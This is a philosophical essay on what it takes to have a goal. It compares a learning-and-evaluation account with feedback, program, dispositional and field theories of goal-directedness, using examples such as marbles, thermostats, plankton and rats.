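# What it takes to have a goal: learning and evaluation as against mere causal tendency

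## The account and the cases it has to sort

In the ordinary sense, a goal is a state of affairs that someone acts to bring about. People have goals, and most observers would say that many other animals do too. Biologists also speak of the goal of a cell's movement or an embryo's growth, and some philosophers have attributed goals to machines. Whether these are all goals in the same sense is an old question in teleology, the branch of philosophy that deals with ends and purposes.

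Take a stone and a rat. The stone rolls off a ledge and comes to rest on the ground. The rat, hungry and in a maze, comes to rest after some wandering beside the food. Both processes have an end state, a state that a process tends to reach whether or not anything aims at it, and in both cases one could in principle trace every cause along the way. Yet few people would say that the stone was trying to get to the ground, and most would say that the rat was looking for food. On one proposal, the difference is that goals belong to creatures that can develop new behaviour and assess whether its consequences are desirable for themselves. Call this the learning-and-evaluation account. It sets three conditions:

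1. The learning condition: the creature can develop behaviour that its fixed make-up did not already contain.
2. The evaluation condition: the creature registers consequences as better or worse, and this shapes what it does later.
3. The ownership condition: the standard of better and worse belongs to the creature, and not to a designer, user or observer.

These ideas have separate defenders in philosophy, biology and psychology, who do not always want each other's company.

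The rat meets all three. Rats have to learn to press a lever for food. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes how they press less if the food starts to arrive whether or not they press, so they have learned something about what pressing brings. Evaluation shows up when the rat's needs change. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* recounts an experiment in which hungry rats learned one action for food pellets and another for sugar solution. When the rats were later thirsty, they worked harder for the solution only if they had first been allowed to drink it while thirsty. The thirst that made the drink better was the rat's own, even though the experimenter chose the liquid and built the apparatus.

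Psychologists have a similar formal definition. *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits* defines an action as goal-directed if it combines knowledge of what the action causes with the present value of that outcome. This matches much of the first two conditions but leaves out the third, ownership, presumably because no one doubts that the hunger in a rat experiment is the rat's own. Ownership starts to matter when the comparison includes tools and machines.

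### Goals, end states, functions and uses

Any process that settles somewhere has an end state, so having one is not enough for having a goal. Calling the ground a falling stone's goal adds nothing to the law of falling bodies. A goal also need not be an end state, since it may never come about. Someone who spends ten years searching for a manuscript that burned long ago has a goal for the whole ten years.

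A function is what a trait or part is for. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996, revised February 2026) presents this analysis alongside later ones that tie functions to natural selection. On those later analyses, a trait's function is roughly the effect for which selection favoured it. Noses hold up spectacles, but they did not evolve for that reason, so holding up spectacles is a lucky use rather than a function.

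Functions and goals attach to different things. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that one can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is. Antlers are structures, and only activities, processes and behaviours can have goals. The goal of a behaviour can also be a goal of the animal. If the goal of a swallow's migration is to reach a warmer place, then that is the swallow's goal too. Functions do not always carry over to the animal in this way. The function of a stag's heart is to pump blood, but it would be odd to call that the function of the stag.

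A tool's purpose belongs to its user. A hammer is for driving nails because people make and use it for that. When a carpenter props a door open with it, it is for propping the door, though nothing in the hammer has changed. Plato, in the *Timaeus*, explained living things in a somewhat similar way, as the work of a divine craftsman directed towards a good outside them, whereas Aristotle placed the end of a living thing's development inside the living thing. The ownership condition agrees with Aristotle on this. The other two conditions are stricter than his view, since he found an inner end in any developing organism, whether or not it could learn.

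### Wright's plankton

The goal of a behaviour and its function often look the same. A bird's courtship dance, for example, has the function of getting a mate, and a mate is also what the bird is after. In 1973, Wright described a case in which the two differ. Freshwater plankton change their depth during the day. He wrote that the goal of this behaviour is to keep the light around them roughly constant, which an experimenter can establish using artificial lamps. The function, he thought, is to keep the oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight.

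Okasha agrees that light is the main cue, but thinks the benefit is more likely safety from predators than oxygen. Research on plankton supports him. Hahn, Effertz and colleagues (2019), in *5α-cyprinol sulfate, a bile salt from fish, induces diel vertical migration*, identified the substance in water where fish had lived that triggers daily migration in the water flea *Daphnia*. It is a bile salt that works at picomolar concentrations. Pohnert (2019), in *Finding the fish factor*, explains that where there are fish, the water fleas spend the day in deeper, darker water where the fish cannot see them. Oxygen looks like a poor candidate in at least one lake. Dickerson, Jechow and colleagues (2026), in *High-resolution in situ imaging reveals size-specific moonlight responses in zooplankton*, measured it at all depths of their site in Lake Stechlin, Germany, and found no shortage that would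 bear on migration. The goal also needs a small correction, from keeping light constant to something closer to avoiding too much light. According to *Animal behavior is central in shaping the realized diel light niche*, migrating animals commonly stay below the depth at which light reaches a certain threshold, and that depth moves with the sun.

The better biology makes the example less tidy, however. Wright had allowed that a function might be a correlate of the goal (something that merely goes along with it) or a further consequence of it. Okasha grants correlates and doubts consequences. Suppose a behaviour *b* brings about a goal *g*, and *g* brings about a benefit *c*:

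*b* → *g* → *c*

If *c* helps the animal survive and reproduce, then so does *g*, through *c*, and convention is the only reason biologists don't call *g* the function. In Wright's example, oxygen was a correlate of light. Safety from fish is harder to classify as a correlate of dim water, because dim water protects a water flea by hiding it. If the dimness causes the safety, then by Okasha's own reasoning keeping to dim water can be the function as well as the goal.

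The cues the plankton follow are still distinct from what benefits them. The bile salt can set off the migration when no fish is present, and the plankton also respond to lamps. Researchers can find out which cues a behaviour tracks by manipulating them, but to find its function they have to ask how it benefited the animal's ancestors. Neither inquiry settles whether the plankton have a goal on the learning-and-evaluation account. Wright's lamp experiments cannot show whether a water flea would learn to stay near the surface if bright water became the safe place, or whether it registers bright water as worse.

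### Three settings for goal talk

Wright's readers in the 1970s would not have asked for that kind of evidence, because they used the word "goal" more broadly. Okasha distinguishes three settings in which scientists and philosophers attribute goals to living things.

In the middle of the twentieth century, biologists and philosophers debated how to define goal-directedness objectively, without bringing back the idea that evolution follows a plan. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh coined "teleonomic" for systems that are goal-directed in this sense. Both groups applied the idea broadly. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr included the early folding of an embryo, the control of body temperature, a bacterium's movement towards oxygen and a salmon's return to the stream where it hatched. The philosopher Ernest Nagel included the regulation of water in human blood. Nagel looked for the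 common feature in plasticity and persistence, meaning that a system reaches the same end by different routes and despite disturbances, while Mayr looked for it in an evolved program inside the organism.

In the study of animal cognition, "goal-directed" has a narrower meaning. Behaviour is goal-directed if it stems from a mental representation of the goal, so that the animal acts because of something like a desire and something like a belief about how to satisfy it. Opinions differ widely on which organisms qualify. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no creature without language has beliefs or desires, while the biologist Dennis Bray has credited single cells with "knowledge" of their surroundings. Carolyn Ristau, who studied piping plovers, holds a position between these. When a predator comes near, the plover feigns a broken wing and adjusts the display to the predator's movements.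 Ristau argues that it does this because it wants to lead the intruder away from its young.

In evolutionary explanations, "goal" has its own meaning. A biologist may say that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they want the queen's offspring to grow up instead. The "goal" here is the behaviour's evolutionary function, not a wish the bee has. This way of speaking works only while the organism's traits serve the same end. Okasha's example of where it fails is an ant infected with a liver fluke. Every evening the parasite makes the ant climb a blade of grass and clamp itself to the tip. The climb is a means to the fluke's end rather than the ant's, because a sheep may swallow the ant there and the fluke needs a sheep to complete its life cycle.

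Okasha gives the example of an insect flying towards a light to show how far the first two uses diverge. Mayr and Nagel would have called this behaviour goal-directed. Animal cognition researchers consider it a hardwired response, and use it as their standard contrast with goal-directed behaviour, such as a rat finding its way out of a maze.

The insect at the lamp has since turned out not to be steering towards the light. For *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024) filmed insects around lamps in the field and tracked others with motion capture in the laboratory. The insects mostly flew at right angles to the light, with their backs tilted towards it. Under an open sky, turning its back to the brightest region helps an insect stay upright, but near a lamp the same response bends its path into loops or tips it over. When the researchers bounced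 the light off a white sheet overhead, so that it resembled the sky, the insects flew normally underneath.

Okasha's contrast still holds if one redescribes the behaviour. In the mid-century sense, the insect's goal would be to keep its back to the brightest part of its surroundings, rather than to reach the lamp. In the cognitive sense, it has no goal if the tilt is a reflex. In the evolutionary sense, its goal is to stay upright. The insect also illustrates Wright's point more clearly than the plankton do. Under the sky, brightness correlates with "up" but doesn't cause it, and beside a lamp the insect can keep its back to the light and still crash because it isn't upright.

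So two people who disagree about whether the insect has a goal may agree about the insect itself. Some disputes over goals are of this kind, and no further experiment will settle them. The learning-and-evaluation account is closest to the cognitive setting, where Okasha names flexibility, novelty and the ability to learn as the features to look for. But he doubts that any fully explicit list of criteria can replace judgement, and the account is an explicit list. If someone from the older debate objects that the account changes the subject, its defenders have to show that their narrower concept explains something the broader one leaves out, because they cannot reply that the older writers misused a word.

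### The test cases

Seven cases, from the stone to the person, put the account and its rivals under pressure in different places.

| Case | Where the process leads | Why it is a test |
|---|---|---|
| Stone | The ground | It has an end state and, on almost any view, no goal |
| Marble in a bowl | The bottom of the bowl | It gets there from any starting point and returns after a push |
| Thermostat | A room at the set temperature | It corrects errors, but a person chose the temperature |
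| Bacterium | Water with more oxygen | It is alive and responds to its surroundings, with no nervous system |
| Digger wasp | A burrow stocked with crickets | Its behaviour is elaborate and has a reputation for being rigid |
| Rat | Food | It learns, and what it works for depends on its needs |
| Person | Whatever the person is after | It is the clearest case of having goals, including remote ones |

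Daniel Dennett, Douglas Hofstadter and other philosophers and cognitive scientists made the Sphex wasp famous with a story in which an observer can make the wasp repeat one routine endlessly. Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the observation to the French entomologist Henri Fabre in 1879 and judges the anecdote questionable.

A good definition must at least sort the clear cases correctly, excluding the stone and the marble and including the person. The ethologist David McFarland disputed even this, arguing that human behaviour is not truly goal-directed either. Mayr and Nagel mostly assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed and tested their definitions against those processes. People disagree about the thermostat, the bacterium and the wasp before any definition is proposed, so these cases can't be used as tests, and a surprising result for the wasp doesn't by itself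 show that a definition has failed.

The account should also explain why the line falls where it does, which a list of the clear cases, or a stipulation that only animals with brains have goals, would not do even if it sorted those cases correctly. The feature that separates the cases is hard to find. Nagel objected to Mayr that if running on an inner program makes a process goal-directed, then the knee reflex qualifies, and Nagel thought it plainly should not. The explanation should also pick out which goal a creature has, since an observer can easily name the wrong one, as the example of the insects at the lamp shows.

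Finally, the definition must allow for goals that nobody reaches. A salmon may swim towards the stream where it hatched even after the stream has dried up. Okasha counts this among the problems that defeat attempts to define goals by feedback alone, since there is no stream left against which to measure the fish's position. On the learning-and-evaluation account, a rat that searches an empty maze is looking for food because searching led to food before and the food was good. Those causes are in the past, so the absence of food now does not change them. This answer is harder to apply to a person who pursues something that no one has ever had, such as a proof of an unproved theorem. The person has no earlier success with that proof to learn from, so a defender of the account must explain how learning from consequences a creature has experienced enables it to pursue ones it can only conceive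 of.

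## Falling objects, settling marbles and thermostats

The psychologist Albert Weiss thought that a purpose might be nothing more than the outcome a process regularly reaches. In a 1925 book he described a raindrop that falls from leaf to leaf, reaches the ground, and runs through a brook and then a river to the sea. If we talk about the drop as if it were a person, he wrote, "it is the purpose of every drop of rain to get to the ocean", and this means only that nearly every drop gets there. Each fall from one leaf to the next then counts as a means to that end. He thought human behaviour was a more complicated case of this.

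The psychologist Hull (1937), in *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior*, quoted the passage with some admiration and then asked for the proof. He took Weiss to mean that raindrops and people both reduce to electrons and protons. To show this, Weiss would have had to deduce from statements about electrons and protons that animals vary their attempts when blocked, react before a danger arrives, and apply what they have learned to new problems. Weiss never attempted this deduction, and even if someone completed it, it would show only that purposeful creatures obey physics. It would not make the raindrop purposeful or explain what distinguishes purposeful creatures from everything else that obeys physics.

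Water flows wherever gravity and the ground let it go. A raindrop usually reaches the sea because most land slopes that way, but rain that falls near the Great Salt Lake in Utah runs into the lake, which has no outlet, and stays there until it evaporates. So the drop isn't heading for the sea in particular. If it had a purpose, "going downhill" would describe it better than "reaching the ocean", but saying that water goes downhill only restates the law of gravity.

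In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James compared how iron filings and a lover respond to an obstacle. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they press against it and stay there. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing stops him, but if someone builds a wall between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. James concluded that the filings have a fixed path, which may or may not lead to the magnet depending on accidents, while the lover has a fixed end and can change his path indefinitely.

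This rules out the filings, but the raindrop largely passes, since water runs round a boulder and rises behind a dam until it spills over. Water cannot go back uphill to find a better route, whereas Romeo can walk away from Juliet's window to fetch a ladder. Requiring detours of that kind would exclude the raindrop, but it would also exclude thermostats and kidneys, which the philosophers and biologists in the mid-century debate mostly wanted their definition to cover. They needed a different way to exclude the raindrop.

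### Physical law and inner program

Mayr answered that an evolved program, by which he mostly meant instructions in DNA, guides goal-directed processes to their endpoints. By contrast, he used "teleomatic" for processes that reach an end through physical law alone, such as a stone falling or a hot iron cooling. As Okasha explains, Mayr's account removes the worry that a goal would have to cause things before it exists, because the program is there before the process starts.

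Mayr also distinguished closed programs, whose instructions are all inherited, from open ones, which experience can modify. He thought most complex animal behaviour came from open programs. But he considered a closed program enough for a goal, so he would have rejected the learning condition.

Nagel thought the idea of an open program obscure, and he doubted that Mayr could exclude automatic processes without also excluding the workings of a clock, which Mayr wanted to include. His main objection was that nobody can see the program. People judge whether something is goal-directed by watching what it does, so he thought the definition should be about behaviour. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how people recognise a thing and what makes it that thing are separate questions. For example, people recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew that its atomic number is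 what makes it gold.

Okasha's own objection is that the genome doesn't start and steer a process in the way Mayr's program is supposed to. Genes matter to all the processes on Mayr's list, but whether a gene is active often depends on conditions around it. Okasha would rather look for an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end state and helps bring it about. In the simplest version, the system compares this inner state with actual conditions and then changes those conditions.

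Requiring a system to represent its goal would exclude the stone, which contains nothing that stands for the ground. It would probably include the thermostat, since the dial's position stands for a temperature and the mechanism compares the room's temperature with it. Embryos are a harder case, because something in a tadpole's genome would have to represent the adult frog, and Okasha notes that this is more controversial than saying that a brain represents the world.

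### A marble passes both tests

Nagel instead defined goal-directedness by two observable features, plasticity and persistence. Plasticity is the ability to reach a goal from different starting positions and by different routes. Persistence is continuing toward the goal despite disturbances, which he required only within limits. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, illustrates both with a falcon. Wherever someone puts it down in a grassy field, it will head for any nearby prey, and it will change its flight if the prey moves or something blocks the way.

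Nagel's own example was the water in a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. Bedau describes a simplified version in *Goal-directed systems and the good*. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and the concentration returns to its previous level. Neither plasticity nor persistence is defined in terms of wanting or intending, so if the two were enough for having a goal, one could explain goals in purely causal terms.

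But a marble in a bowl has both properties. Let *x* be the marble's distance from the lowest point, *x′* its velocity and *x″* its acceleration. For small distances, and ignoring the marble's spin,

m·x″ = −k·x − c·x′

Here *m* is the mass, *k* measures how strongly gravity and the curve of the bowl push the marble back per unit of distance from the bottom, and *c* measures the drag. The first term always points towards the bottom and the second always opposes the motion.

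To see where the marble ends up, follow its energy:

E = ½·m·x′² + ½·k·x²

The equation of motion implies that *E* changes at the rate −c·x′². This is negative whenever the marble is moving, so the marble loses energy as it moves. It cannot come to rest partway up, because the push towards the bottom would set it moving again. It can come to rest only at the bottom, where *E* is zero. This holds wherever the marble starts, so the marble is plastic.

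A push changes only the marble's position and velocity. The equation doesn't depend on how the marble got them, so a pushed marble is just a marble with a new starting point. By the same argument, it will end up at the bottom, provided the push didn't send it over the rim. The marble is therefore persistent too, for the same reason that it is plastic.

Suppose the marble weighs 20 grams, the bowl curves with a radius of 10 centimetres, and the drag constant is 0.02 kilograms per second. The marble swings back and forth about every 0.6 seconds, and the swings shrink by a factor of about 2.7 every two seconds. If it starts 3 centimetres from the bottom, after ten seconds it swings only about 0.2 millimetres to either side. In this model the marble never stops completely, but this doesn't disqualify it, because Nagel's approach also allows systems that keep getting closer to their end state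 without reaching it.

A thermostat looks like a much better candidate for a goal. Ordinary ones switch a heater on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. A version that adjusts the heat smoothly is easier to write down. If *T* is the room's temperature, *O* the temperature outdoors and *S* the setting, then as long as the room is below the setting,

C·T′ = h·(O − T) + K·(S − T)

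*C* is the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, *h* is how fast heat leaks out per degree of difference between indoors and outdoors, and *K* is how much heat the heater supplies for each degree the room is below the setting. If *h* is 100 watts per degree, *K* is 900 watts per degree and the setting is 20 degrees, the room settles at 19 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside, and at 18 when it is zero outside. Without the heater, the room would settle at the outdoor temperature.

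Mathematically, however, this is no different from the marble. If the marble is in honey thick enough for its inertia not to matter, its equation reduces to c·x′ = −k·x. The room's temperature, measured from the point where it settles, follows an equation of the same form. A steady breeze moves the marble's resting place a little, as cold weather moves the room's, and a steeper bowl reduces the shift as a stronger heater does. Even a room with no heater is plastic and persistent, with the outdoor temperature as its end state.

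The thermostat and the marble differ in the mechanisms that produce their constants. In the thermostat, a thermometer registers the room's temperature and controls a heater that has its own supply of energy. The marble's position and the shape of the bowl directly determine the force on the marble, without anything registering where it is.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Three researchers had already built a theory of purpose on machinery of this kind. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns. *The Engineering of Purpose* recounts how they and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth concluded that a machine could behave like a human operator only if it was goal-directed, and that being goal-directed required negative feedback. Perry had discussed thermostats and steam-engine governors in connection with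 purpose even earlier, in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917).

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) define behaviour very broadly as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy for it, and passive if not. Active behaviour is purposeful if one can interpret it as directed to a goal, which they describe as a final condition in which the thing reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.

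In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define purposeful behavior as behavior that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. They admit that this is vague, but they deny that purpose is only a matter of interpretation. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the purpose, and the muscles then act without separate commands. They also deny that every machine has purposes. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its movement doesn't tend towards any final condition. A gun can be fired at random, so reaching a target isn't built into how it works, as it is for a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism.

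The important part of the mechanism is feedback. In positive feedback, some of a system's output adds to its input, as when a microphone stands too near its loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. In negative feedback, the remaining distance from the goal controls the output and keeps it from overshooting. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that negative feedback controls while it is under way. This excludes a snake's strike at a frog, which is too fast for any signal from the frog to reach the snake's muscles in time. They still count the strike as purposeful, by a looser standard under which some signal from the goal has to direct the behaviour at some time.

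Their theory also explains one way of missing a goal. A machine that steers toward a moving light may overshoot, correct too hard and overshoot further the other way, until it misses altogether. Something similar happens when patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, try to drink a glass of water. They seem normal at rest, but as the glass nears the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement, an idea they would have been unlikely to reach by noting only that hands usually arrive at mouths.

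"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) excludes the marble from purposeful behavior at an early stage, because the marble supplies none of the energy for its own movement. The paper's definition of purpose does not require learning. It predicts that an engineer of the time could build a robot that moved faster and more powerfully than an animal but had only rudimentary learning and memory, and it does not treat this limitation as a reason to deny that the robot has purposes.

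The philosopher Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected to nearly every step. If behaviour is any change with respect to the surroundings, then a perfectly still object behaves whenever the things around it move. He could find no special meaning for "correlation", and in the ordinary sense two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation. Final conditions are then very easy to reach, since even a stone lying on the ground has a definite spatial relation to the ground. He also found it difficult to identify the goal of any inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. When a torpedo hits a ship and explodes, its movement ends with the pieces on the seabed, but everyone says that its goal was the ship, perhaps because everyone knows what torpedoes are for.

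Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor emphatically objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down, and asked whether its behaviour would need a different analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls were steering it instead of a driver. They also argued that a machine's goal can differ from what its designer wanted, since a weapon could home in on innocent people against its designer's intentions.

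The weapon example answers part of Taylor's objection. To find out what the weapon was tracking, engineers would have to examine its sensors and steering, and relying on the designer's intentions could mislead them. The car example is less convincing. It shows that a driver and a machine can produce the same chase, but this would convince only someone who already thinks that a purpose consists in the chase. A driver who recognised the man as his brother might brake, whereas the machine would do so only if someone had designed it to.

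Sometimes the thing an animal seeks is not there, as with the salmon whose stream has dried up. Israel Scheffler raised this problem in a 1959 essay. His best-known example is a cat that crouches in front of an empty mousehole, waiting for a mouse, though there is no mouse to send it signals.

If we drop the requirement that the goal object exists, then, as Tugby explains, nothing in the cat's behaviour shows which goal it has. Crouching is also consistent with waiting for a bird. Considering what the cat would have done doesn't identify the goal either. The cat would have gone after a mouse if one had appeared, but it might well have gone after a bird too, and it is still not waiting for a bird. One could say that the cat's intention determines its goal, but someone who set out to explain goals without intentions can't appeal to that.

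Tugby concludes that it is hard to find a "what would have happened" definition that avoids counterexamples without becoming circular or trivial. Philosophers had the same trouble when they tried to define dispositions such as fragility by what would happen to a glass if someone struck it. Some now treat dispositions as real properties that can't be reduced to anything simpler, and Tugby explores the idea that goal-directedness is one of these properties. This might solve the problem with the cat, but it doesn't obviously help with the marble, which also has a disposition to return to the bottom of the bowl.

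### The equilibrium problem

Bedau calls the difficulty the marble raises the equilibrium problem. Many systems settle into a steady state and return to it after a disturbance. Some of these, such as the system that regulates water in the blood, are goal-directed. A marble in a bowl and a pendulum slowed by friction are not, but they pass the same tests.

One response is to accept that falling objects, settling marbles and thermostats all have goals. Nagel himself thought this would make the concept of a goal superfluous, and Bedau adds that it would misdescribe faulty systems. A thermostat whose thermometer reads two degrees too high will persistently keep the room about two degrees too cool. By the behavioural test, the cooler temperature would be its goal and nothing would be wrong with it. Another response is to say that a system has a goal only if people take an interest in its end state.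 But there are surely undiscovered organisms whose goals interest nobody, and caring a great deal where a marble ends up doesn't give it a goal.

So Nagel added a third requirement to plasticity and persistence, which he took from the biologist Gerd Sommerhoff. The variables that govern the behaviour must be independent, meaning that within limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others. This was meant to exclude marbles as too simple to have goals, since in the equation above the value of *x* determines the force, −k·x. But Nagel didn't make clear which variables have to be independent, and Bedau works through six versions of the requirement, labelled S1 to S6.

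S1 requires only that at least two independent variables govern the system. An ideal marble or pendulum does not satisfy it. Bedau describes a "rubber pendulum", whose bob hangs from a rubber band that changes length with the temperature. He also describes a "balloon pendulum", which hangs from a drifting balloon, so that gravity pulls on it slightly less when the balloon is higher. Temperature and air pressure vary independently of gravity, so both pendulums satisfy S1, but neither has any more of a goal than an ordinary pendulum. Most real pendulums also satisfy S1, because air resistance and other outside influences affect them.

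S2 requires at least two independent restoring forces. The blood has two, the kidneys and the muscles, while the rubber and balloon pendulums have only gravity. But if a pendulum has a steel bob and a magnet underneath, gravity and magnetism both bring the bob back, and the pendulum still has no goal.

According to S3, the restoring forces must also be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but also the blood. The kidneys and muscles each respond to the concentration of water, not to each other, so they are no better coordinated than gravity and a magnet.

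S4 requires the forces that restore a system to be independent of the forces that disturb it. None of the pendulums satisfies this condition, but neither does any system that works properly. A system is persistent because its restoring forces match whatever disturbs it, so the two cannot be independent.

Nagel's own revision, which became S5, allows for this. Disturbing and restoring forces must be independent except where the system itself links them. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a constant speed. Two metal balls spin on a shaft that the engine turns. If the engine speeds up, they fly further apart and partly close the steam valve, and if it slows down, they drop and open it. If the governor is disconnected, the balls can be any distance apart at any engine speed, so no law of nature was linking the two. Bedau replies that smashing a marble's bowl also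 breaks the link. The forces on the marble no longer balance, which shows that the bowl's structure was linking them.

Finally, S6 requires that the connection between disturbing and restoring forces not be simple and direct. Bedau responds by complicating a pendulum. He hangs it from the bob of another, adds an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and makes the temperature of a rubber band depend on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. These additions make the causal connections very indirect without giving the pendulum a goal.

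This works well against the six conditions. It works less well against the 1943 idea, because none of Bedau's additions measures how far the bob is from its resting place. Suppose a detector measured that distance and adjusted the current in the electromagnet to bring the bob back. If someone set the detector badly, it would be wrong, and it would hold the bob off centre while everything else worked as before. Nothing in an ordinary pendulum can be wrong in this way. Smashing the bowl also doesn't seem quite like disconnecting the governor, because a governor's arms are a separate part that responds to the engine's speed, and a bowl has no such part. Bedau mentions accounts based on internal feedback only in a note, where he says that analogous conclusions apply to them.

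He could still ask why a detector should give a pendulum a goal when a magnet didn't. On his view the pendulum lacks a goal because nothing benefits, and adding a detector need not change that. A toilet cistern would also have goals, because its float opens a valve as the water falls and closes it as the water rises, and many people would be reluctant to accept that. In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, Yin makes a more recent case for feedback, arguing that organisms are collections of negative feedback systems that control their perceptual inputs. This may describe a rat well, but it doesn't yet distinguish a rat from a thermostat, which controls the reading on its own thermometer.

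### Field theory

In 2012 the biologist Daniel McShea tried to revive the older approach by looking outside the system. He proposed that every seemingly goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure that directs it in a general way without determining exactly what it does. He and the philosopher Gunnar Babcock have since developed this idea into what they call field theory. A bacterium that swims towards sugar, for instance, moves through a region where the concentration of sugar rises towards the source. This gradient guides the bacterium wherever it starts and wherever a current carries it. So the gradient explains both its plasticity and its persistence, without requiring a program or a picture of the goal inside the bacterium.

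The theory can also explain some cases in which the goal object is missing. A torpedo that homes in on sound will follow a decoy that makes the noise of a ship, because the decoy produces a real sound field. The cat at the mousehole may be responding to a lingering smell. A person looking for a manuscript that burned years ago is harder to explain, since it isn't clear what field would surround something that no longer exists.

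On the equilibrium problem, a marble in a bowl is a very clear case of a thing moving inside a larger structure that directs it. Shaking the table makes the marble jitter unpredictably, and the bowl then guides it only in a general way, but this no more gives the marble a goal than changes in temperature gave one to the rubber pendulum. So a defender can't set the bacterium apart by answering that the gradient leaves it some freedom in how it swims, whereas gravity and the bowl determine the marble's path completely.

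Another defence is that goal-directedness comes in degrees and the marble has very little of it. Whether it does depends on the measure. If the measure is how reliably a thing returns to its end state, the marble does extremely well, since it comes back after every push that leaves it in the bowl. People often do badly because, as Okasha observes, they may pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, and they sometimes give up when an attempt fails. By that measure, a marble would be more goal-directed than someone who abandons a plan because it turned out to be bad. Field theorists could add that a thing must register the field it is in and use its own energy to follow it. That would exclude the marble, but only because of the two added requirements, and Rosenblueth and colleagues already had both in 1943.

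## Developing new behaviour

A thermostat, unlike a marble, registers its surroundings and has its own supply of energy, but it has only one way of responding to cold. If someone removes the heater, the thermostat will keep sending the same signal to switch it on, however many times this fails. A cat whose usual route to food stops working tries other routes, and the next day it starts with the one that worked. On the learning-and-evaluation account, only something like the cat can have a goal, because only the cat can develop behaviour that its fixed make-up did not already contain.

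This wording needs tightening, because animals inherit the ability to learn. In a sense, a kitten's make-up already contains everything the cat will ever do, given what is going to happen to it. To get round this, separate how an animal responds from how experience changes its responses. Let *s* be what the animal senses, *d* its internal state (how hungry it is, for example) and *r* what it does. A fixed responder follows a rule

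r = f(s, d)

that stays the same all its life, apart from growth and injury. A learner's rule changes:

r = fₙ(s, d)

fₙ₊₁ = L(fₙ, s, r, o)

Here *fₙ* is the animal's way of responding after *n* experiences, *o* is whatever followed the response, and *L* is how experience changes the way it responds. The animal inherits *L* and a starting point, *f₀*, but not *f₅₀*, which also depends on its first fifty experiences.

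One could still describe the learner as following a single fixed rule that takes its whole past as input, so the equations alone don't show which creatures learn, but an experiment can. We could put two equally hungry animals with the same genes and upbringing in the same box. Clawing a wire loop has always opened the door for the first animal, while the door has opened for the second at exactly the same moments, whatever it was doing. If only the first now goes straight to the loop, the difference comes from what clawing led to in that animal's life.

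Growth can also produce behaviour that an animal has never shown before. In the 1870s the naturalist Douglas Spalding kept young swallows in boxes too small for them to spread their wings. When he let them out, they flew without having learned how.

### Five kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example | What is different afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory adjustment | Eyes get used to a dark room | Sensitivity, until the light returns |
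| Habituation | A snail stops withdrawing when someone keeps tapping its shell | An existing response is weaker |
| Association between stimuli | A dog salivates at a sound that usually comes before food | An existing response has a new trigger |
| Instrumental learning | A cat claws the loop that opened its cage before | The animal repeats what worked |
| Invention of a new means | A crow bends a wire to make a hook | The animal does something it has never tried |

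The eyes and the snail show no new behaviour, since only how readily an old response occurs changes. It is less clear whether the dog does. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Tolman described all learning as attaching responses to stimuli that did not originally produce them. On that description, a dog that salivates at a sound has learned something new in the same way as a child who learns the piano. But the child has also put finger movements into an order that no one is born with, whereas the dog salivates much as it always did.

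Association also ranks below instrumental learning because the results of the behaviour play no part in the learning. The dog's food arrives whether or not it salivates. In 1969 the psychologists David and Harriet Williams lit a small key on the wall of a cage shortly before giving a pigeon grain. Pigeons began to peck at the key, and many kept pecking even when every peck cancelled the grain. Pecking at a lit key was new for these birds, but its results can't explain why they kept doing it, since it only lost them food. Association can therefore produce new behaviour without producing the kind that makes people want to speak of a goal.

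Invention seems to be the clearest case of new behaviour, but it is hard to identify with certainty. In 2002 researchers in Oxford reported that a New Caledonian crow called Betty had bent a straight piece of wire into a hook after another crow flew off with the one they had supplied. She used her hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. In 2016 another group reported that wild-caught crows of the same species often bend twigs when they make tools. So Betty may have applied an old technique to a new material, and nobody knows how much of that technique crows inherit.

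An animal may also learn something without showing it. *Edward Tolman*, an outline of Tolman's theory, describes rats that wandered through a maze without any reward. When food appeared at the end, they mastered the maze almost immediately. They had evidently learned the layout earlier, though their behaviour had not shown it. This is a reason to ask what behaviour a creature can develop as well as what it has already done.

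### From a mark of mind to a mark of purpose

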